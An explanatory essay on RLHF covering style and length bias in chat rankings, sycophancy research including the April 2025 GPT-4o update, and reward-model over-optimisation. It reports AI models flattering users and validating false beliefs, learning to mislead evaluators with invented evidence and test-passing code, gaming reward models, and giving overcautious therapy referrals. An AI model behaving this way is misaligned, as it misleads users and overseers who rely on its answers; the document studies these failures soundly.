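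### The defence of style

Lambert objects to the common dismissal of RLHF as "just style transfer". He argues that people consistently value style and that it is closely tied to the information itself. He points out that retellings of familiar material, such as *Sapiens*, can become bestsellers. He also notes that many people thought Meta's Llama 3 chat models had high Arena scores because they were more succinct and clever than their rivals. He argues that training that makes a model more fun to use is valuable regardless of its effect on test scores.

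Longer answers can be part of that value. Starling Beta, a 2024 model made by training an existing chat model with a reward model and PPO, wrote longer answers than the original and ranked ten places higher on Arena. Lambert thinks the extra length helped the people who rated it.

Supporters of this defence could accept that it has limits. In a study of AI coaches, *Substance over Style* (2025), people's overall ranking of the coaches followed their ratings of substance more closely than their ratings of style. They particularly disliked a motivational tone and encouragement when these came without useful advice. Arena's votes also mostly capture first impressions, and someone who enjoys a lively manner once may tire of it after twenty emails.

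The statistical corrections don't separate helpful length from padding either. If a better explanation needs more words, the regression will attribute part of its advantage to length and remove it. LMSYS acknowledged this and proposed randomised trials. In both rounds of voting on RSI Arena, Nvidia's own chat model was level with the model GPT-6 Astra had trained after style control was applied. But when visitors compared the two directly in a short extra round after the second, Nvidia's model won 39 of 65 comparisons and lost 18. If its longer answers contained more useful material, the corrected rating understated how good it was.

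Between the first and second rounds, the ten AI systems received the votes on their models and trained them for three more days. The results suggest that length helps up to a point. The model with the shortest answers improved the most, even after the correction for style, as its median length rose from 61 tokens to 508. The Astra-trained model cut its median from 519 tokens to 305 and kept its place in the ranking. Another model improved substantially while its answers stayed about the same length. These comparisons are only suggestive, because the training also changed other things and the two rounds had different questions.

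A better experiment would vary one feature at a time. *RM-Bench* (2024), a test for reward models, does this for formatting. It includes detailed answers with and without Markdown (the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type), and the wording is meant to be the same in both versions. If a reward model scores one version higher, it is responding to the formatting. The test can't isolate length in the same way, because its short answers contain less information than its detailed ones.

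To identify padding, researchers could remove sentences that seem redundant from an answer, give readers either version at random and test what they can do with it. For a recipe, they could check whether the dish turned out right, how long it took and whether the cook had to ask again. The missing sentences were padding if readers of the shorter version did just as well in less time, and useful if those readers made more mistakes. Asking people which version they prefer would not settle whether the sentences were useful. Wu and Aji, in *Style Over Substance*, gave crowdworkers, experts and language models deliberately flawed answers to judge, and found a worrying bias in how they rated factual errors.

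### Chat scores, mathematics and code

Training for chat can also weaken a model's other skills. Alibaba reported that DPO improved people's ratings of its first Qwen models, developed in 2023, but lowered their benchmark scores. Lambert says that several early projects saw the same thing, and that repeated or very extensive preference training could make a model much worse at mathematics and coding. He suspected that the problem was mostly caused by the data. That is plausible, since a dataset that favours friendly, well-organised replies may contain few pairs in which the better answer is the one with the correct proof.

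Judging models by chat alone could hide the damage. *Style Outweighs Substance* found no correlation between the preferences of language models acting as judges and more concrete measures of alignment.

More recent open models show that the trade-off is avoidable. After DPO, Tülu 3 gave chattier answers but was also better at mathematics, coding and instruction-following than the SFT version, and Lambert cites similar gains for Olmo 3 and SmolLM3. Developers still sometimes have to choose between these skills and higher chat scores. Olmo 3's team released a checkpoint that was better at mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of others that LLM judges rated higher on chat.

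RSI Arena recently compared benchmark scores with people's ratings of ten models. A summary score from 12 benchmarks correlated fairly well with the ratings, at 0.73 on a scale where 1 means identical order. The correlation was 0.95 for WildBench, in which a language model judges chat answers, but only 0.10 for the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition. With ten models, a correlation below about 0.65 could easily be due to chance.

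The model with the best AIME score ranked eighth of ten with arena visitors. It had trained on long reasoning traces and solved 66.7% of the AIME problems, compared with 21.7% for Nvidia's chat model with reasoning switched off. Visitors could not see its reasoning, which used up the entire length limit in 8.6% of its answers. The site then had to prompt it for a final answer, so some visitors got a short or rushed reply.

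## Do annotators reward answers that flatter the user?

Visitors to Arena can see whether an answer agrees with them. If people tend to choose the agreeable answer, a model trained on their choices may learn to agree with users who are wrong. Researchers use the term sycophancy for agreeing with or flattering users when the answer should correct or qualify what they said. But an agreeable answer can also win because the user was right, so counting how often agreement wins doesn't show whether annotators reward flattery.

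### What a rating records

A rating may reflect what pleases users now, what they would endorse on reflection, or what does them good. The nurse with the cover letter might enjoy praise for her draft today but, after seeing some successful applications a month later, wish the chatbot had told her to start again. Even advice she approves of on reflection could be wrong for this clinic. Her thumbs-up records how she felt about the reply at the time, and is evidence of what she would later endorse or what would help her only as far as she can foresee those things.

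Philosophers have long objected to equating people's preferences with their interests. Preferences can rest on false beliefs, as when someone reaches for a glass of cleaning fluid thinking it is water. People also lower their hopes to fit their circumstances, so after three rejections a nurse may stop wanting a job she would have enjoyed. And a product can create the wants it satisfies. If months of praise from a chatbot make someone dislike criticism, her high ratings for more praise don't show that the chatbot helped her. A common response is to count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed and had thought carefully. Nobody can observe those preferences, so a developer who adopts this standard has to use a guess as another proxy.

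The usual reply is that overriding what people say they want is paternalistic. Adults mostly know more about their own lives than an annotator or a company does, and they are entitled to make their own mistakes. A company that decides what is good for its users may also favor its own interests and conclude that they should use its product more. The reply is strong on questions of taste and values, and when a model refuses to help. It is much weaker against correcting a factual error, because the user still makes the decision, as the nurse does if she learns that her letter is too long and sends it anyway.

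### The standard account

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, reward models learn this preference from their choices, and training then makes the language model agree too much. Much of the early evidence came from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023).

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" (2023) first examined five assistants of that time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user questioned a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most.

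None of this identifies the cause, so the researchers turned to the data. They took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's crowdworkers, and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature $\phi_i$ was +1, 0 or −1, and a logistic regression estimated how much weight $\alpha_i$ it carried in people's choices:

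$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

The feature with the largest effect raised an answer's chance of beating an otherwise equal one by about six percentage points, to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. Together, the 23 features predicted 71.3% of unseen choices, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

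A further test used 266 common misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored an answer that persuasively agreed with the misconception higher than one that simply corrected it 95% of the time. That figure overstates how much the model favors flattery, because the correction included no explanation and the agreeing answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Corrections that included an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

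Crowdworkers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access and, more importantly, did not hold the misconceptions themselves. The experiment therefore measured whether outsiders can spot a persuasive falsehood, not whether people reward answers that flatter them.

Reinforcement learning against the reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy in Claude 2, but using the reward model to pick the best-scoring of up to 32 answers from an earlier model reduced others. Some sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning, so pretraining or supervised fine-tuning must have contributed. Sharma and colleagues also found that picking answers with the same reward model gave less sycophantic results if the conversation opened with a request for the truth. The reward model could evidently distinguish the answers to some extent, but truthfulness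 counted for less in its scores without that request.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's thumbs-up data came from the users the answers were meant for, who had something at stake. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

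The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One of them was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the total reward gives weight $w$ to thumbs and $1-w$ to the main signal. An honest reply beats a flattering one by one point on the main signal and loses by two points on thumbs. Its overall lead is

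$$(1-w)-2w=1-3w$$

With $w=0.3$ the honest reply still scores 0.1 points higher, but with $w=0.4$ the flattering one scores 0.2 points higher. A modest change in $w$ therefore reverses which reply training reinforces, with both signals unchanged.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither of its two reports describes an experiment that removes one change at a time. It is therefore uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy. The company also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that memory does so broadly.

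Before launch, the model did well on the standard test sets, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Users also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. Such tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they share a weakness with the reward signal they were supposed to check. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

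By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and proposed giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would move the rating closer to what users endorse on reflection, though people can stay satisfied for a long time with advice that harms them.

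The episode complicates the idea that a dataset gets better as its judges become more like its users. ChatGPT's users knew what they had meant to ask, while hired annotators have to guess. But the users were also judging replies about their own plans and quarrels, so they had more reason than annotators to enjoy being told they were right.

### Meta's test of the standard account

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user. Researchers often count both as sycophancy. A language model first labelled each claim a user made as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of values or impossible to verify. It then rated the reply on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit validation (6). A reply counted as inappropriate agreement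 if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting, even by staying silent, and as inappropriate pushback if it strongly challenged a valid claim.

The grader also labelled the cost of wrongly agreeing, $C_a$, and of wrongly pushing back, $C_p$. These costs bear on the charge of paternalism, because they affect how sure a model should be before it objects. If the user is wrong with probability $p$, objecting does less harm on average when

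$$p>\frac{C_p}{C_a+C_p}$$

If wrongly confirming a drug dose is nine times as harmful as wrongly questioning it, a 10% chance of error is enough to justify a challenge. If wrongly doubting someone's account of being bullied is three times as harmful as wrongly accepting it, the chance of error has to exceed 75% to justify a challenge.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the grader's judgments of 299 replies with the majority view of three of the researchers, and the two matched on 92%. In all 24 mismatches, the grader had flagged a reply that the majority accepted, so its absolute rates are probably too high. When three different language models graded the same replies, they flagged between 30.6% and 42.1% of them, but all three found the same direction of preference in every dataset.

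The researchers applied this measure to HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena's votes and Community Alignment (Meta's dataset of deliberately varied answers). Each gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer had more of a trait, minus the share in which it had less.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
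| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Chosen answer less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap in agreeableness, in points | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Gap in inappropriate pushback | −2.5 | −4.1 | −0.7 |

Much of the preference for agreement was for warranted agreement. When the user made a valid factual claim, the gap in agreeableness was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. The datasets diverged when the user was wrong. On invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

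### Does the study refute the standard account?

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that annotators reward flattery only with some mixtures of claims, users and instructions. Because the gaps in inappropriate agreement are about two points, a reader might be tempted to go further and dismiss the idea that annotators reward flattery at all.

Those gaps are small partly because both answers got the same label in at least 80% of comparisons. A reward model can learn nothing about inappropriate agreement from such pairs. When only one answer agreed inappropriately, the shares in the study imply that annotators chose it 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment. When only one answer wrongly challenged a user who was right, they chose it 41%, 26% and 39% of the time, respectively. Chatbot Arena's visitors therefore rejected undeserved criticism much more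 often than undeserved agreement.

A preference of 55% to 58% can matter, since a similarly slight preference for longer answers made the model trained on WebGPT's data much more long-winded. But nearly every pair differs in length, and only 15% to 20% of pairs in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena differ in inappropriate agreement, so a reward model has fewer chances to learn this preference. The chosen answers may also have won for other reasons, such as better writing. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for 22 other features and still found that matching the user's beliefs had an effect, but they did not separate valid beliefs from invalid ones. Neither study shows how sycophantic a model trained on these comparisons would become, since Meta's researchers did not train one.

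If most users in a dataset are right, annotators will correctly prefer the answer that agrees with the user in most comparisons. A reward model that can't check the users' claims may then learn to favor agreement in general, and give high scores to answers that agree with users who are wrong.

The much smaller gap in Community Alignment is some reason for optimism about better data collection. Its candidate answers came mostly from one model, which helps explain the many ties. Ties explain only part of the small gap, though, because when the answers did differ in agreeableness, the more agreeable one won only 52% of the time, compared with 59% in the other two datasets. Language doesn't explain it either, since the gap was just as small among English comparisons. The researchers suggest that people recruited for a study of values judge answers differently from people voting for a favourite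 model.

### Supportive rubrics and user profiles

Developers increasingly have an LLM judge score answers by a rubric, and a rubric can reward flattery even when no annotator is involved. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to encourage flattery, such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony, and had Claude Opus write a rubric for each. The prompt did not mention sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony included an instruction to favour answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

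Each value also had an opposite rubric that stressed, for instance, accuracy over comfort. The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In this method the model writes several answers to a prompt, here eight, and training favours those that score above the group's average. With $\mu$ and $s$ as the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, an answer with reward $r_i$ gets the advantage

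$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

Dividing by $s$ removes the size of the differences. If seven answers tie and one scores higher, its advantage is practically the same whether it leads by one point or three. A judge's small but consistent preference for validation can therefore have a strong influence when the answers are otherwise equal.

After 1,000 training steps, the models trained on supportive rubrics agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of tests and those trained on the opposite rubrics in 36.93%, a difference of 2.95 points. This difference had been 1.66 points at step 500 and was still growing when training stopped. A model trained with a neutral judge agreed inappropriately in 37.89% of tests, so the supportive rubrics added about two points. The difference between supportive and opposite rubrics was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

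The researchers deliberately chose values that were close to a worst case. When they repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random, some rubrics increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment also used one small model, so it shows how the problem can arise but not how common it is in commercial training.

Information that a model receives while in use had a larger effect. The researchers tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote each message to try to get a model to endorse a dubious claim. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increases ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

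| What came before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| The user's profile | +6.97 |
| The profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| The profile, then a long exchange about science and mathematics | +2.42 |
| A long exchange about science and mathematics | −1.45 |

Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models seem to have responded to what the profile revealed about the person asking. Long personal conversations without a profile added between 1.70 and 2.55 points, even when they came from a different invented user. A profile helps a model fit its answers to one person, which is also the aim of personal fine-tuning. In PRISM-X, fine-tuning made answers more sycophantic, and participants rated such answers higher.

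Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that real profiles are sparser than these synthetic ones, so the effect in ordinary use is probably smaller. The test is also limited because none of its messages contains a valid claim. A model that objected to everything would get a perfect score, but a user with a sound plan would find it very frustrating. The test therefore can't be used to determine whether the highest-scoring models judged well or simply objected often.

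### Warm answers and accuracy

Training on supportive answers can also make a model less accurate, even when every answer is meant to be true. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to respond more warmly. The models' error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points, and the increase was largest when users expressed vulnerability. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) wrote in a press release that the warm models were 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs.

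An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the instructions for rewriting answers in a warmer tone. The new answers had to show empathy, offer reassurance and sound like a trusted friend, while keeping every factual detail and staying about as long as the originals. If the rewrites followed these instructions, a curator who checked them one by one would have found nothing false.

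One possible explanation is that people often soften the truth when they comfort a friend, so a model trained on human writing may associate a warm tone with agreement. Training it to sound warm would then also make it more likely to agree. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), on its web page about the study, gives the example of coughing to stop a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, while a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response", which someone with chest pains could take as encouragement.

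The users had asked for a friendlier tone, but they also got more mistakes, which few of them would have chosen. This makes it harder to defend warmth as a matter of taste, even though many users do prefer a friendly chatbot and a developer who supplied one would be respecting their wishes.

### Wrong answers that persuade annotators

A wrong answer can win approval by flattering the user or by arguing convincingly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to spot. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program.

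Evaluators' approval of the model's answers rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points after RLHF, while correctness barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 65.1% of its answers after training with one reward model, up from 41.0%, and 70.2% with another, up from 46.7%. The model learned to quote selectively and invent supporting evidence. On programming tasks, it wrote code that passed simple tests but failed harder ones.

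These figures are poor evidence of how much ordinary RLHF misleads annotators. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected the bugs for one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that optimising for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

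The evaluators' performance before RLHF is still informative, provided the bugs did not affect it. When choosing which of two answers was correct, they were wrong about 41% to 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A three-minute judgement about a 5,000-token passage is a weak measure of whether an answer is correct, however the model was trained.

### What flattering advice does to people

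When people ask for personal advice, they may prefer answers that harm them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a 2026 *Science* paper by Myra Cheng and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which examined advice about conflicts with other people. AI systems endorsed users' actions more often than humans did, even when those actions were unsafe or unethical. Users could still prefer and trust the sycophantic advice, which gives developers a reason to keep supplying it.

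Flattering answers can also harm people who never rate them. If a chatbot assures a man that he was right to stop speaking to his sister, he may give the reply a thumbs-up, and his sister has no way to object. Even a perfect record of what users want on reflection would not include her preferences.

The evidence on severe harm is harder to interpret. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite a study of chat logs from people who had suffered psychological harm, which found high rates of sycophantic messages. Because the researchers only chose logs from people who had been harmed, the study can't show how often such messages lead to harm, or whether these people would have been unwell anyway.

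### When a momentary rating can be trusted

A rating made on the spot can be trusted more when the rater is likely to notice a serious error. Suppose an annotator compares a correct answer with an agreeable but wrong one. She notices the error with probability $d$ and then always picks the correct answer. If she misses it, she picks the agreeable answer with probability $a$. The wrong answer wins with probability

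$$P(\text{wrong answer wins})=(1-d)\,a$$

With $a=0.8$, the wrong answer wins 40% of the time if the annotator notices half of such errors, and 64% if she notices a fifth. The correct answer wins more often than the wrong one only when she notices more than 37.5% of them. If five annotators like her vote independently and the majority decides, the wrong answer's share falls from 40% to about 32% in the first case but rises from 64% to about 75% in the second.

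People readily notice errors when they can test an answer themselves. A programmer can run a script, and a native speaker can hear that a translation sounds odd. For a joke or a bedtime story, pleasing the reader is most of the purpose, so an immediate rating captures most of what matters. Immediate ratings are a poor guide when the answer concerns the rater's own beliefs, work or conduct and the consequences arrive later, as with a business plan, a symptom or a quarrel. In these cases $d$ is low and $a$ is probably high. The nurse could reliably rate whether a reply about her letter was clear and polite, but she could only guess whether it was right.

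## What happens when training pushes harder on the proxy?

A reward model that scores agreeable answers slightly too highly does limited harm if training changes the language model only a little. Early in training, most changes that raise the score also improve the answers. As the easy improvements run out, more of the gain in score comes from exploiting flaws in the reward model. Eventually the answers can get worse while their scores keep rising, a problem called over-optimisation.

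### Goodhart's law and overfitting

A reward model's score usually remains a useful target for a while, so the best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," is too strong for language models. That wording came later than the economist Charles Goodhart's own 1975 observation, made about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something.

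Lambert distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. A developer can detect an overfitted reward model by testing it on comparisons kept out of training. But if a language model has learned to give every cover letter the confident opening line that its reward model scores highly, its letters for new requests will score well too. The same reward model won't reveal the problem, so somebody has to judge the letters another way.

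Overfitting and overoptimization are related. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. An overfitted reward model also has more flaws for the language model to exploit.

### A reward model in place of people

Finding the point where quality starts to fall would take many human judgements, because the differences are small and researchers have to measure them repeatedly. Gao and colleagues instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing.

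Next, they optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the answers with the gold model. They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest, so the model's parameters stay the same. The other method was reinforcement learning with PPO. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the gold score followed these curves:

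$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The coefficient $a$ determines how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ determines how strongly it later declines. The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ separately for each method. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested up to 60,000.

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$ nats, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The coefficients used for the table, $a=1$ and $b=0.2$, are invented, and the proxy score is set equal to $d$ for simplicity.

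| Answers to choose from ($n$) | KL divergence (nats) | $d$, and proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

The gold score peaks at $d=a/2b=2.5$, or 6.25 nats, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 64 answers gives 92% of the best possible improvement, and choosing from 60,000 gives about the same quality, although the proxy score is nearly twice as high.

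The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. With $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the peak is at $d\approx2.7$, or $d^2\approx7.4$ nats. In an article on Goodhart's law, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to decline. Distances in nats are not directly comparable between the two methods, however. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved much further from the initial model for a similar improvement, and also moved further before quality fell.

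Larger proxy reward models did better. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ worked for every size while $b$ shrank as size increased, so a larger reward model allowed more training before the decline. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

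More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, while training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference. Gao and colleagues could not find an equally tidy rule for the effect of data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the KL divergence the developer allows, they estimate that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

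$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

The smaller term sets the limit. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\log M$ from 8.0 to 12.6. Ignoring constants, a hundred times as much data therefore raises the ceiling by only about 25% and supports about 4.6 more nats of optimisation. A developer who allows more than that risks over-optimising.

The researchers tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. It fitted well, but a version without the square root fitted the smallest proxy almost as well. The evidence that returns diminish sharply is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. The researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and left training for later work.

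### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Random error in a reward model can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy score is the true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow normal distributions with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that an answer with score $s$ has an expected quality of

$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If quality and noise vary equally, an answer that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2, and one that scores 6 has an expected quality of 3. The score is twice the expected quality, but answers with higher scores are still better on average.

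Quality falls only if something else goes wrong. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that training produces answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length may keep rewarding longer answers well past the length readers want. They did not test this explanation separately, but it fits the smaller $b$ of the larger reward models, which presumably score unfamiliar answers more accurately. It also affects which data is worth buying, since more labels on the old answers would mainly reduce noise, while labels on the new answers would train the reward model on cases where its rules stop working.

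### Splitting the comparisons in half

Developers can use real preference data to check for over-optimisation without a gold model. Bai and colleagues split Anthropic's comparisons into two halves and trained a separate reward model on each. They then trained language models against one reward model and used the other only to score the results. The two scores agreed closely until about 150,000 training samples, after which the reward model used for training gave higher scores. From then on, part of the apparent improvement came from quirks in that reward model's half of the data.

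This test needs no new labels, but it can miss errors. The same crowdworkers supplied both halves of the data, so if they generally liked flattery, both reward models would reward it and their scores would agree. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the two models could share failures. So although a gap between the scores is good evidence of a problem, agreement is only weak evidence that the answers are good.

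"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" reports that a model can be over-optimised for one goal and undertrained for another. Earlier in the project, many of the models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. A cautious reply was an easy way to score well on harmlessness, and the models' harmlessness scores had reached the top of the range in the comparison data. Their helpfulness scores were still well within the range, so more helpfulness training could have improved them.

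### Over-optimisation without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether overoptimisation also occurs in DPO, which has no separate reward model to exploit, and in two similar methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and used GPT-4 to measure how often the models' summaries beat those in the dataset.

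All three methods over-optimised, with win rates rising and then falling as the models moved further from their starting point. When the researchers allowed models to move far from that point, they often did best after a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of a single pass. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. IPO models deteriorated less than those trained with the other two methods, and the largest IPO model showed little or no over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, though a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well. Penalising length changed the point at which quality fell but did not prevent the fall.

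The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. "Reward hacking" is a broader term for raising a measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure.

### Accuracy, score and quality

Developers use one measure to train a reward model, another to train the language model and often a third, such as which model users prefer, to evaluate the result. Researchers call the gaps between these measures objective mismatch. Because of these gaps, a reward model that is more accurate on held-out comparisons doesn't necessarily produce a better language model.

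A model trained with DPO contains an implicit reward model, so Rafailov and colleagues could measure how accurately it identified the preferred answer in a pair. For DPO and SLiC, this accuracy had little or no correlation with the quality of the model's summaries. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence for a closer connection, since reward models with equal losses on held-out comparisons seemed to withstand optimisation about equally well. Their labels were noise-free and came from a single gold model, which may have made the loss more informative than it would be with human labels.

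Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, explain why even a good correlation with human ratings is not enough. For a small KL divergence $K$, they approximate the improvement in human ratings as

$$A\sqrt{K}+BK$$

$A$ depends on how well the proxy correlates with people's ratings across all answers. $B$ depends on the shape of the relationship, including how good answers are when their proxy scores are far from average. If two proxies each have a correlation of 0.5 with people's ratings, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, then $A\approx0.71$ for both. At $K=0.1$, training on the one with $B=0$ would raise the average rating by 0.22, while training on the one with $B=-1$ would raise it by only 0.12.

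The researchers estimated both coefficients from summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. Using both, they predicted the improvement on other items more accurately than with $A$ alone. But they tested predictions only up to $K=0.1$ nats, and picking the better of two answers already corresponds to 0.19 nats. The method can help a developer decide whether to start optimising against a proxy, but it can't predict when quality will begin to fall.

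### What a gold model can't show about users

The experiments with gold models measure the gap between a proxy and the reward model that labelled its data. Gao and colleagues pointed out that these experiments leave out the mismatch between annotators' labels and what people actually want. The gold model's labels always favoured the answer it scored higher, so by definition they contained no mistakes, and they were free of the inconsistencies that fatigue and disagreement cause among human annotators.

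Aouad and colleagues covered some of this by randomly changing about a third of the labels, and improvement still grew slowly with the number of comparisons. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but a shared preference for flattery does not. The gold model had also learned from InstructGPT's annotators, so some of the improvement it measured could have been over-optimisation by a user's standards. If so, real quality would peak earlier than the gold score. The gold and proxy models also shared an architecture, so they may have made the same mistakes.

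The curves are therefore better evidence for the general pattern than for any particular stopping point. A developer can't assume from them that users of a different model will be satisfied up to a limit of 6 or 10 nats.

### Four defences

The KL penalty in the training objective keeps the language model close to its starting point. When Gao and colleagues varied its strength, the gold score at each distance from that point stayed the same, and a stronger penalty only made the model stop moving away sooner. They warned that this result might depend on their settings, and Lambert holds that a stronger penalty does reduce over-optimisation at a given distance, though training may take longer. Bai and colleagues used a penalty of 0.001 points per nat, and the divergence was usually below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. They thought it might be unnecessary.

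A KL penalty of any size also restrains good and bad changes alike. A model that switches to British spelling in every answer may have a large KL divergence from the original model without harming anyone, while one that adds a false reassurance to a few medical answers may have almost none.

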